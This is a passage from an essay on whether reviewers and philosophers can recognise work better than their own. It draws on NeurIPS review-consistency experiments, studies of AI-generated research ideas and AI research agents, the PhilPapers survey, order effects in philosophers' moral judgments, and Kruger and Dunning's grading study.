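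Philosophers almost never get this second kind of evidence, so the part of the scientific record most relevant to philosophy is how well scientists judge work by reading it, before further experiments can correct them.

### Two committees and the same papers

The NeurIPS experiment that Leike cites was a repeat of an earlier one. In 2014, the conference's chairs sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees in the 2021 repeat disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%.

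If both committees in 2021 had accepted papers at random, at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 35% of them. They disagreed on fewer, so reviewers were responding to something in the papers. But each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Leike's more impressive figure, 94% agreement about the most highly rated papers, seems to come from the same experiment. If each committee had accepted only the papers it chose for a talk or a special mention, one would have accepted 29 papers and the other 25, with only three in common. They would still have agreed on about 94% of the 882 papers, because both would have rejected nearly everything. Two committees choosing the same numbers of papers at random would also have agreed on about 94%, so the figure is very weak evidence that reviewers can pick out the best work.

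If every paper has a right decision, one committee was wrong each time the two disagreed, so the committees were wrong at least 11.5% of the time on average. The real figure could be much higher. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by the number of references would be perfectly consistent without being right.

However, many of these papers may not have had a right decision. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the chairs responsible for split papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of the responses, the chairs said that the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Other splits were more serious. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed, and on 24 papers the committees reached opposite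 decisions even though each was unanimous.

In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) help explain the splits by dividing the 2021 reviews into individual claims. When one committee raised a point, the other raised it only about a third of the time. They estimate that a single reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that a large pool of similar reviewers would raise, and that the reviewed paper itself clearly refutes 18% of the concrete criticisms. An AI model judged which criticisms were refuted, using final versions that the authors may have revised after the reviews, so the true figure may be lower than 18%.

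### Scores and later influence

Seven years after the first experiment, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with how often other researchers had cited each paper. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) rose together perfectly, and 0 would mean no such relationship. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is too small to distinguish from zero. For the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

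This is roughly what we would expect if judges can't recognise quality far above their own level. A reviewer might easily tell a bad paper from a decent one, but not a decent one from a great one. A more mundane explanation is that accepted papers nearly all have high scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to hide a correlation that would be visible across all the papers. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, since a mediocre paper on a fashionable topic can collect hundreds.

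Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations better than the scores they gave, with a correlation of 0.25 for accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence suspect this is partly because clear writing both makes reviewers more confident and attracts citations.

### Planted errors

We can't tell from any of this how often the reviewers were right, because nobody knew which judgments were correct. Schroter and colleagues (2008) addressed this by adding nine major and five minor errors to each of three medical papers, then sending the papers to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about peer review and predatory publishers, reports that the reviewers found an average of between 2.6 and 3 of the nine major errors. In an earlier study, described in *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% of reviewers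 of a fictitious paper failed to notice that its results did not support its conclusions.

The papers were reports of randomised trials, and many of the reviewers could presumably have designed a trial without most of these errors. If so, the work was not too advanced for them to understand. A doctor who would never forget to hide from her own patients which treatment they are getting may still fail to notice that someone else forgot. So the gap r − c can be negative for spotting errors, at least when the judge is busy and the author isn't.

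Training reviewers doesn't obviously help. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials of training with 616 reviewers and found that it had no effect on the quality of their reports, although the results varied a lot between trials.

A reviewer who finds three major errors has plenty of reason to reject a paper, even if she misses six more, so these results don't imply that the reviewers would have accepted two thirds of bad papers. A bad paper is more likely to get through if it has only one major error. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of spotting it. Three reviewers will all miss it about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), but ten will all miss it less than 3% of the time. This is a good reason to expect many readers to do better than a few. But if everybody in the field has learned to overlook the error, the tenth reader is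 no more likely to spot it than the first.

### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

Experts can judge the same ideas before and after someone carries them out, which is a direct way to see what experiments add. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) makes this comparison for 43 research ideas about language models, 19 written by human experts and 24 by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In an earlier study, experts had rated the ideas from written proposals alone. Si and colleagues then assigned each idea at random to a researcher with relevant interests, who spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Fifty-eight experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

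The average scores, out of ten, were as follows:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Experts who read only the proposals rated the AI's ideas clearly higher than the human ideas. After the experiments, the AI's ideas scored lower on every measure, though these final differences could be due to chance. The firmer result is the drop in scores, which was significantly larger for the AI's ideas on all four measures. Scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases, so the experts' ratings of the proposals gave little indication of which projects would turn out well.

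The AI model is old, so this is poor evidence about how good AI's ideas are today. But it is still good evidence about the judges, who were experienced researchers assessing a familiar kind of idea. They gave higher marks to the group of ideas that did no better in practice.

One reason is that the first group of experts, who read only the proposals, often assumed the method would work. A reviewer of one AI proposal wrote that it would be a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". When the results were available, almost all reviewers considered them, and a method that barely beat a simple alternative got a low score. The first group could not have learned these results by reading the proposals more carefully.

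But the reviewers also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing costs that the first group had overlooked. Some of these faults were present in the original plan and became obvious only when someone wrote it up in detail. Philosophers can also correct some early enthusiasm by working an idea out in full. For example, a theory of knowledge may sound excellent in conversation and fail when its author tries to write down the definition. However, philosophers have no equivalent of running an experiment and discovering that the method doesn't work.

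The study covered only research on new ways of prompting language models, and the experts judged short proposals. Readers of a finished philosophy paper have much more to judge it by.

### Judges who had already done the research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper, who knew the question unusually well, then reviewed the agent's paper as if for NeurIPS. The scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

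One question was how to detect when a certain kind of AI model becomes less accurate because its data have changed. The agent tried several warning signs from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such sign would beat simpler methods. Any careful reader could have caught the error in this inference. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the paper, called it "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

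Other problems were visible only to someone who knew the field. Viet Nguyen knew from his own experience that these warning signs fail, so the agent's negative results did not surprise him. He recognised the alternative method it recommended as either an already published method or part of another one. He also knew that the code for a rival method was public, and asked why the agent had instead compared its work with its own imitation of that method. A reader from outside the field might have thought the recommended method was new and had beaten its rival.

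The other question was whether researchers can control a language model's personality by directly adjusting the numbers it learned in training. An outsider could see that the agent's paper was dense and that the agent had chosen the personality traits by hand. But David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute also knew that the harmful behaviour the agent had failed to produce is hard to produce, and he was suspicious of its small, home-made datasets. He could also tell that one of the agent's minor findings was new, which counted in its favour.

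Reviewers with this much knowledge may also be unfair. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way. In a side comment, Africa complained that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's paper, which the agent had never seen. Still, the main criticisms don't seem to depend on this.

Several AI reviewers also read the drafts. They found many of the faults that the human experts found, but listed the most damaging ones alongside minor complaints. One tool recommended accepting early drafts. The agents' own AI reviewers never did, and Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it. But they admit that a reviewer who rejected everything would have done just as well, since both papers were bad. For the same reason, the human reviews don't show that people can recognise research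 that is better than their own.

The case studies illustrate where expert judgement comes from. Viet Nguyen ran no new experiments for the review, but he could assess the warning signs by reading about them because he knew from past experiments how such signs behave in practice. A philosopher who has spent months on a question also has an advantage over outsiders, because she knows the earlier arguments and the usual replies. But she knows only which arguments failed to convince people, which is a less reliable guide than knowing which methods failed.

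### Science as a whole

One could reply that these studies test only single reviewers, who are careless, and committees, whose decisions are partly random, while science as a whole seems to recognise good work in the end. The papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 give this some support. Of the 680 that Cortes and Lawrence traced, 427 appeared in other journals or conferences, and one has more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Other researchers evidently saw something in it that the committee had missed. It is harder to find good papers that science as a whole missed, because a paper that nobody ever noticed leaves no record of its quality.

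Some of this improvement comes simply from having more readers. Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = f + b + e

Here f is the part of a paper's score that all its reviewers share, b is how generous a reviewer is in general, and e is that reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. After removing b, they found that f and e each accounted for about half of the remaining variation. If the particular opinions are independent, they cancel out as more reviewers read the paper, and the average gets closer to f.

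Cortes and Lawrence call f the paper's objective quality, but in their model f is only what reviewers' judgements have in common. If reviewers all overrate papers with difficult-looking mathematics, that mistake is part of f, and adding reviewers will not remove it. The same caution applies to Liu and colleagues' finding that a checklist of common criticisms cut the error in people's rankings of papers by more than half. They measured error against the order from NeurIPS 2021, so the checklist brought people closer to other reviewers, but not necessarily closer to the truth.

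Experiments can correct a shared mistake. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. He had a good deal of evidence, including matching fossils and rocks on opposite sides of the Atlantic, but most geologists still rejected the idea after decades of reading and arguing. They accepted it in the 1960s, largely because of new measurements of the sea floor. This fits Carlsmith's suggestion that scientists owe much of their good record to experiments.

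However, scientists can sometimes recognise a good theory before experiments confirm it. Max Planck was defending Einstein's special theory of relativity within about a year of its publication in 1905, although measurements of fast electrons seemed to count against it. He recognised its quality mainly by reading it, but he could also see that it fitted many earlier experiments. His example is easy to remember because later experiments proved him right, whereas physicists who were equally impressed by theories that failed are less famous.

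So it is hard to say how much of science's long-run success depends on experiments. They don't deserve all the credit in these cases, since readers also find errors and work out ideas in detail. But experiments seem to matter most where the whole field is wrong in the same way, which is also where extra readers help least.

Philosophy probably still benefits from having many readers. Thousands of philosophers can look for a counterexample to a new definition, and only one has to find it. A journal that wrongly rejects a paper may not keep it from readers for long. Over several decades, a philosopher's fame and friends should also have less influence on how people judge her arguments.

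Experiments mostly can't correct philosophy as they correct science. They can help when an argument relies on a factual premise. If a philosopher claims that it is fine to boil lobsters alive because they can't feel pain, biologists could show that she is wrong about lobsters. But if she says that their pain doesn't matter, and the rest of her profession agrees, no measurement will correct them as evidence from the sea floor corrected the geologists who had rejected Wegener's claim that continents move.

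## Do philosophers recognise better work than they can produce?

If a whole profession wrongly believes that a lobster's pain doesn't matter, only more philosophy can correct the mistake. Someone has to write a better argument, and the others have to recognise that it is better. Most philosophers could probably name a paper they wish they had written, which is some evidence that they can recognise work better than their own. But most could also name a brilliant paper whose conclusion they think is false.

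### Van Inwagen and Lewis

In *Quam dilecta*, an essay about his religious faith, Peter van Inwagen (1994) gave a famous example of admiring a philosopher while rejecting his conclusions. Van Inwagen believes that nobody could have free will if earlier events determined everything people do, that ways the world might have been are not physical objects, and that people are not stretched out in time as they are in space. David Lewis, one of the most admired philosophers of the last century, rejected all three claims. Yet van Inwagen thought that Lewis had "truly formidable intelligence and insight and ability" and perfectly understood every argument van Inwagen could offer. He asked how he could then be justified in keeping his own beliefs.

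At least one of these two excellent philosophers must have understood the arguments about free will and still got the answer wrong. So being very good at philosophy doesn't guarantee that someone will recognise the truth when a rival presents it.

The example also gives Adelstein some support, because van Inwagen rated Lewis extremely highly while thinking him wrong about major questions. If philosophers could judge one another only by how often they agreed, as Nguyen's agreement problem supposes, van Inwagen should have thought less of Lewis. This doesn't show that van Inwagen could recognise work above his own level, though, because he was a leading metaphysician himself and Lewis may not have been much better.

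Overcoming Bias' *Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis* quotes a version of the passage in which van Inwagen tries to explain what justifies him in disagreeing with Lewis. His best guess is that he has some insight into these three questions that Lewis lacks, and that he doesn't know how to communicate it. If he is right, the insight won't appear in his papers, so a judge who reads both philosophers can't use it to decide between them. Lewis could have made the same guess about himself.

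Kenyon (2020), in *Peer Idealization and Internal Examples in the Epistemology of Disagreement*, warns that examples about famous philosophers make both sides look ideal, which hides the ordinary ways colleagues can be wrong. A very good philosopher might misjudge an argument because she read it carelessly as a student, or because she defended the opposite view in her first book. This explanation is more hopeful than van Inwagen's, since a critic can point out a careless reading but not a missing insight. But Lewis and van Inwagen both had excellent critics for decades, and neither gave up his position on free will.

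Van Inwagen thinks the same puzzle arises outside philosophy. Suppose an archaeologist believes that people used an object from a Neolithic tomb in a fertility rite, while his rival, Professor Graves, believes they used it to wind flax. If the evidence supports the first belief, it is odd that Graves, who knows all of it, isn't convinced. However, new evidence might one day settle their dispute, such as traces of flax on a similar object, while nobody expects a find like that to settle the dispute about free will.

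### The ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian

Adelstein concedes that even a perfectly skilled philosopher might reach false conclusions. He says the ideal Kantian, who thinks some acts are wrong however much good they do, may be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian, who thinks people should do whatever produces the most wellbeing. If so, philosophers could keep getting more competent without ever agreeing.

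Suppose an editor receives a hundred papers on ethics, half of them Kantian and half utilitarian, and picks the ten best. If skill is unrelated to truth, she will pick about five of each, even if she judges skill perfectly. If eighty had been Kantian, she would have picked about eight Kantian papers. Her selection would improve the quality of the arguments but leave the balance of opinion roughly unchanged.

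Adelstein doubts that skill and truth are so unrelated. He points out that people reject many consistent views, such as the view that the universe appeared five minutes ago with every sign of great age. Good judgement must therefore involve more than avoiding contradictions. This seems right, but almost everyone rejects the five-minute universe, so the example doesn't show that more competent people see truths that less competent people miss.

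He compares philosophy with biology. Someone who knows enough biology can see that the theory of evolution is true, and he thinks there is presumably some level of philosophical competence at which people can see that certain moral theories are true. But biologists could use fossils, and later genes, to check which of their clever colleagues were right. If philosophical skill lets people see which theories are true without such evidence, we might expect highly skilled philosophers to agree more than they do.

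### How much philosophers agree

David Chalmers, in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), uses a 2009 PhilPapers survey to measure disagreement among philosophers. The survey went to about 2,000 members of 99 leading philosophy departments, mostly in the English-speaking tradition, and about 47% answered. Each question offered two to four positions, and respondents could accept one, lean towards one, or give another answer.

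At most one answer to each question can be correct, so the results put an upper limit on how many of these philosophers are right. The table gives the most popular position on six of the thirty questions and the smallest possible share of philosophers who missed the right answer.

| Question | Most popular position | Share | Missed the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| External world | It is real and we can know about it | 82% | at least 18% |
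| God | There is no god | 73% | at least 27% |
| Free will | It is compatible with determinism | 59% | at least 41% |
| Mind | It is physical | 57% | at least 43% |
| Status of morality | Moral realism | 56% | at least 44% |
| Theory of right action | Deontology, the family that includes Kant's theory | 26% | at least 68% |

In the last row, more people gave some other answer (32%) than chose any one of the three theories listed, so at least 68% were wrong even if every other answer was correct. The true error rates could be much higher. Only 15% accepted or leaned towards theism, so if there is a god, 85% did not favour the correct view.

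Some of these people had never worked on the question, and others thought it was too unclear to answer. But most had presumably come across the main arguments on each side of at least the famous disputes. If philosophers could reliably tell which of two good arguments had a true conclusion, they would not be this divided.

The survey is now seventeen years old, but Chalmers also compares mathematics and philosophy over a longer period. In 1900 David Hilbert listed 23 important unsolved problems in mathematics. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of them and partly solved another seven. Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912, and philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of its problems.

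One reply is that philosophers do settle questions, but people then stop calling those questions philosophy. Physics was once part of philosophy, and psychology and economics separated from it later. Chalmers says this would explain why philosophers disagree about the remaining questions, but would not show that they agree more than he thinks. He also accepts that there has been some progress. If philosophers have moved towards the truth, perhaps 10–20% more of them now have true beliefs about the big questions of 1809 than did at the time.

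Adelstein could answer that philosophers aren't competent enough yet. Very able naturalists disagreed about the origin of species before Darwin, and it would have been a mistake to conclude that no biologist would ever recognise the right theory. This is a fair reply, and nothing in the survey refutes it. But it implies that seeing the truth about ethics takes more competence than almost anyone has reached, so we can't learn from the human record whether any level of competence is enough.

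### Which case came first

Philosophers often test a theory by asking what to say about an imagined case, as Gettier did with Smith and the coins. In the 2000s, experimenters found that students' verdicts on such cases depended on irrelevant things, such as which case they read first. Some philosophers replied that trained philosophers would do better. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, calls this reply the expertise defence and notes that it is relatively easy to test. Tobia and his co-authors add that the defence requires philosophers' verdicts to be both different from other people's and better.

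Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of moral cases to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and varied the order of the cases in each pair. One pair contrasted a drunk driver who hits a tree with one who hits a girl. Another contrasted snatching a drowning person's life vest with failing to offer him one. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected the comparison groups. In one example from Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (2011), 54% of philosophers gave a certain answer when the cases came in one order and 73% when they came in the other. Among those with a PhD in ethics, the figures were 50% and 75%.

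Philosophers had an even better chance to show their expertise in a second study, which Schwitzgebel and Cushman published in 2015 as *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. The researchers recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. All read about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people unless someone acts. In the Switch case, someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the Push case, someone pushes a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of it. In the Drop case, someone pulls a lever that drops a person in front of it.

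Each participant rated Switch and one of the other two on a scale from extremely good to extremely bad. Half had to wait fifteen seconds before answering, with instructions to consider arguments on both sides and how they might respond to different versions of the case. Most philosophers know these cases well, so they could easily have guessed what was coming next.

People who read Switch first tended to rate it as better than the other case, while people who read it second were more likely to rate both cases the same. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The comparison included only 99 specialists, so the difference between them and their colleagues may be due to chance. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no kind of expertise that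 reduced the effect of order, and the effect was no smaller for philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion. Making people reflect changed some of their ratings, but order still mattered just as much.

These figures imply a minimum rate of error. If 26% of specialists give equal ratings with one order and 56% with the other, at least 30% would change their answer if the order were reversed. The cases either are morally equivalent or aren't, so each of those people would be wrong with one of the two orders. Ignoring sampling error, an average of at least 15% of the specialists are therefore wrong about a problem they know very well. The real rate could be much higher, because this calculation doesn't count people who would be wrong with both orders.

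The participants also read about a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, while the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. Other participants read the same choice described in terms of how many would die. Schwitzgebel and Cushman combined the results with those for a similar case about a nuclear accident, and found that 32% of philosophers chose the risky option when the wording was about saving people and 79% when it was about people dying.

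By the same reasoning, at least 47% of the philosophers would have changed their answer because of the wording. This could be reasonable, because both programmes save 200 people on average, and a philosopher who thinks they are equally good could let the wording decide. The psychologist David Mandel suggests another defence, that people may understand "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second case people read, but it had less.

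### From verdicts to arguments

None of these participants was judging a piece of philosophy. They typically spent about a minute on a very short story, whereas a referee may spend days on a paper. But a referee often has to judge a case to assess an argument. The doctrine of double effect says, roughly, that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. Many people find the doctrine attractive because it explains why Push seems worse than Switch. If reading Push first leads a referee to think the two cases are equally bad, a paper defending the doctrine may look weaker to her than it otherwise would.

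The evidence that this happens is mixed. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading the cases in one order and 46% after reading them in the other. In the 2015 study the figures were 59% and 62%, a small difference in the opposite direction. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers' opinions about a different principle, on whether it is worse to harm someone face to face, depended on whether they had read Push or Drop, and they found no such effect for non-philosophers. Philosophers may be more inclined to make their principles fit their verdicts. That is normally a virtue, but it can spread a mistake about one case to a whole theory.

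Schwitzgebel (2015) suggests that philosophers' verdicts may not be stable enough to build theories on, though he grants that two published critiques of this research make valuable points. He and Cushman were surprised by their own results, and are still inclined to think that a philosopher like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote classic papers about the trolley problem, would not change her mind because of the order in which the cases were presented.

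Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite some evidence in philosophers' favour. The psychologist Deanna Kuhn found in 1991 that philosophy graduate students were much better than several other groups, including schoolteachers, at evaluating arguments and evidence. This is more relevant to Adelstein's argument than verdicts about boxcars, because the students were assessing reasoning. But it doesn't show that philosophers are better at recognising good arguments than at producing them, since they may be better than those groups at both.

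Their training may not be the reason either. Another study found that a 40-hour course in formal logic did not improve undergraduates' performance on card problems like the one with E, K, 4 and 7. Philosophy departments may attract people who are already good at judging arguments.

### How philosophers could learn to recognise good work

Theodore Bach, in *In Defence of Armchair Expertise*, considers a more general reason for doubt. It is roughly the following argument:

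1. Professional philosophers produce more accurate theories than beginners only if they have had clear feedback on whether their attempts succeeded.
2. They can get this feedback only if they can recognise what would count as an accurate theory.
3. They can't recognise this.
4. So professional philosophers do not produce more accurate theories than beginners.

The first premise relies on research into other kinds of expert. Experienced chess players, weather forecasters and livestock judges are better than novices, and they quickly find out when they are wrong. Stockbrokers, clinical psychiatrists and long-term political forecasters generally find out late or never, and they do little or no better than novices. Simple statistical formulas have outperformed parole experts at predicting which prisoners will reoffend.

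Bach thinks philosophers have a different problem from these unsuccessful experts. A forecaster who predicts lasting peace knows that a world war would prove him wrong, even if he has to wait thirty years to find out. Two philosophers who disagree about whether the mind is physical usually disagree about what counts as evidence, not about what will happen, so waiting won't help them settle the question.

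The argument implies that people can't get better at producing accurate theories unless they, or their teachers, can already recognise accurate ones. Most people would say that professional philosophers have more accurate theories than first-year students. If they are right, and the first two premises are true, then somebody can recognise accurate philosophy. So the same two premises can support Adelstein or his critics, depending on whether one is more confident that philosophers have improved or that they can't recognise success.

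Bach rejects the sceptical conclusion. He proposes that philosophers can get feedback from a theory's simplicity and its power to unify different facts. Suppose a student has one theory that explains separately why lying, theft and assault are wrong, and another that explains all three in the same way. She can see without any experiment that the second theory unifies more. If theories that unify more are more likely to be true, she can learn from her attempts to build them.

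This is a sensible account of how philosophers could learn to rank theories, but a less convincing one of how they could learn which theories are true. The traditional definition of knowledge is simpler than almost all its proposed replacements, yet most philosophers have rejected it as false because of their verdicts about Smith and his coins. They therefore have to weigh simplicity against verdicts about cases, and nobody has a test of how much weight each should get.

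Bach himself warns that a quack doctor can give his pupils prompt, clear feedback on the rules for using snake oil, and they may become extremely good at following them, but their patients won't get better. Similarly, a philosophy department could train students to recognise exactly the work it admires. Its examiners would then agree about almost every essay, but their agreement would not show that they were rewarding good philosophy.

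### Judging a paper without knowing who wrote it

Rich Eva, Hadsell and Huitt, in *Publishing Robots*, imagine a referee who reads a superb paper, feels underqualified to judge it, and is about to recommend it when she learns that an AI wrote all of it. They argue that she should still recommend it, because journals exist to publish excellent philosophy. In this example, they assume that a referee can recognise excellent work by reading it, even when it is better than her own.

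An experiment published in 2023 gives some reason for caution. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained an AI model on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Eva and colleagues report that experts on Dennett had difficulty telling his words from the model's. If the model's answers were worse philosophy than Dennett's, the difference mostly didn't help the experts tell them apart. But the experts were trying to identify the author rather than judge quality, and some of the imitations may have been good answers. The model is also far behind current ones, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

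In a July 2026 Daily Nous post on AI-written philosophy, Schwitzgebel says that human authorship is evidence of a text's quality even if an AI could have produced the same words. Identical papers must be equally good, but authorship can still be evidence of quality if readers can't fully judge a paper by reading it.

Suppose a referee approves 90% of good papers and 20% of bad ones. If half of the papers from one source are good, about 82% of the ones she approves will be good (0.45 out of 0.55). If only a tenth of the papers from another source are good, the figure falls to 33% (0.09 out of 0.27), even though she reads them just as carefully. If she never approved a bad paper, all the papers she approved would be good, whatever their source.

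Schwitzgebel's advice is reasonable only because philosophers' unaided reading is unreliable, which should worry anyone who wants philosophers to assess AIs. His claim that human experts think better than AI models could also become outdated. A referee who still trusted human authors over AI models would then reject good work.

Some philosophers who commented on the post think journals are only a partial solution. One said that papers vary widely in quality even at some of the top journals, and that the author's identity is still useful evidence of quality after publication. If so, referees are accepting much work that other philosophers consider far weaker. Alternatively, those philosophers may rate famous authors' papers more highly because they know who wrote them. We can't tell which from their opinions alone.

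Matthew Braham, another commenter, compared his own marking of 49 students' short answers to an ethics exam question with Claude's. He asked Claude to write a model answer from his lecture notes and a scheme for awarding marks. He concluded that Claude had marked better than he had. He had missed things, been kinder to neat handwriting, and gone through spells of being lenient and then harsh, even though the answers were presumably well below his own level. His conclusion is a small example of recognising work better than one's own, although he had the lecture notes to check it against.

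### What philosophers manage to agree on

Philosophers do sometimes agree, and what they agree on helps to show what they are good at recognising. Chalmers says that they have largely agreed on various smaller claims and, like van Inwagen, he thinks they are especially good at ruling out particular views. One of his examples is the claim that knowledge is not simply justified true belief. Ballantyne (2014) quotes Lewis's remark that philosophers can't defeat their opponents "by sheer force of argument", though even Lewis thought that Gettier might be an exception.

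We would expect this if philosophers can usually recognise an error once somebody has pointed it out. The response to Gettier's counterexample is still the best evidence of a gap between recognising good philosophy and producing it. But it doesn't show that philosophers can find such errors by reading carefully, and most evidently hadn't found this one.

The evidence that philosophers can rank work above their own level is weaker. Kuhn's results and van Inwagen's opinion of Lewis suggest that philosophers can recognise skill, including in people they disagree with. But van Inwagen was judging someone close to his own level, and Kuhn was comparing groups of people. A better test would be to have philosophers rank unsigned papers, some much better than anything they could write, and compare their rankings with a verdict that didn't depend on the authors' fame. Such a verdict would be hard to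 find, though the opinion of specialists several decades later might be good enough.

There is little reason to think that philosophers can accept only good work. Many accepted the traditional definition of knowledge until Gettier's paper appeared. They may have done better with papers that made more modest claims, but Schwitzgebel relies on authors and journals, which suggests that he, at least, doesn't trust his own reading to catch every serious flaw.

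Philosophers do worst at recognising which conclusions are true. If there is a correct theory of right action, at least two thirds of the philosophers in the survey failed to identify it, although presumably many of them could have fairly summarised the case for each theory and named its most skilful defenders.

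## Does the gap narrow as competence rises?

Nearly all the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey were professionals, so their disagreement shows that professionals often fail to recognise true conclusions. It does not show whether better philosophers would do better. Adelstein's plan depends on how judgement changes with skill, because as his judges improve, they must still be able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Psychologists and computer scientists have compared judges of different skill, but nearly always on questions with known answers.

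Finding out whether the gap narrows requires measuring both abilities at each level of competence. Showing only that better judges recognise more is not enough, because the level of work they can produce may have risen faster.

### Students grading other students

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued that doing something well often takes the same skills as telling whether anyone has done it well. Their main example is grammar. A person who can't write a grammatical sentence will probably also struggle to recognise one.

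Eighty-four students at Cornell University took a test of twenty grammar questions. Each question underlined part of a sentence, and the student had to leave that part alone or choose one of four rewordings. A few weeks later, 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter came back. Each looked at five other students' completed tests and estimated how many questions each person had got right.

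The top students' grades had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom students' grades. The top students' grades were off by about two questions per test, and the bottom students' grades by about three and a half.

So the better students were better judges, but this doesn't tell us who had the larger gap. The tests they graded had an average score of about 13 out of 20. The bottom students had averaged about 9, so they were mostly grading work better than their own. The top students had averaged about 16, so they were mostly grading worse work, and nobody tested whether they could recognise grammar that was better than their own. The weakest students' 0.37 is above zero, which suggests that they could recognise better work to some extent.

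A simple model shows how they might have done it. Suppose Sam gets 10 of the 20 questions right and grades other tests by comparing them with his own answers. He gives a perfect test only 10 out of 20, but he gives a test with 10 right answers about 6, because people who make mistakes independently rarely pick the same wrong option. So he still ranks the perfect test first. Dana, who gets 16 right, would give the same two tests 16 and about 8.5. Her grades are almost twice as far apart as Sam's, so chance is less likely to reverse her ranking.

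This partly answers Nguyen's agreement problem. Sam can never rank anyone above himself, since he would give full marks only to a copy of his own test. But he can rank other people correctly, including people much better than he is, if there are enough questions and their mistakes are independent of his. If other students share his mistakes, though, he will reward them for it and could rank a mediocre test above a perfect one.

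### Overconfidence and statistics

Kruger and Dunning claimed that the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. On a logic test in their study, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but thought they were at the 62nd.

Critics reply that much of this is a statistical effect. Fortune (2023) explains that measuring people against their peers, rather than against their own scores, grossly exaggerates how far the bottom quarter overestimate themselves. Someone near the bottom also has almost no room to guess too low. Kruger and Dunning accept that if people's guesses are only loosely related to their scores, the lowest scorers are virtually certain to guess too high, but they reply that the top students should then have underestimated themselves by about as much, and they didn't.

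This reply is weak, because most people also think they are somewhat above average. If every student had guessed the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter would have guessed 53 points too high and the top quarter only 21 points too low. The raw scores on the logic test show a similar pattern. The bottom quarter got 9.6 questions right and guessed 14.2, and the top quarter got 16.9 right and guessed 14.0. Those guesses give us little reason to think the strong students had any more insight into their own performance.

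This criticism doesn't apply to the result about grading, which doesn't depend on what people thought of themselves, but that result comes from only 36 students. Kruger and Dunning also gave half of a group of 140 students about ten minutes of training on card problems like the one with E, K, 4 and 7. They report that improving people's skills helped them recognise the limits of their abilities. The training came after the test, so low scores alone can't explain the change. Both results suggest that recognition improves along with production, but people who hold the sceptical view and people who think the gap is constant would both predict that.

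### When the best answer looks wrong

After grading the five tests, the top students correctly raised their opinion of how they compared with the class. The bottom students did not lower theirs, even though they had just seen several tests better than their own.

Dunning (2015) reviews this kind of research in *On Identifying Human Capital* and argues more broadly that most people have flawed expertise, so they fail to recognise genius in other people and the best of the ideas they hear. Dunning and Cone call this problem the Cassandra quandary, after the prophet in Greek myth whose true predictions nobody believed. Dunning adds that asking a crowd can make things worse when too few of its members can identify the best idea.

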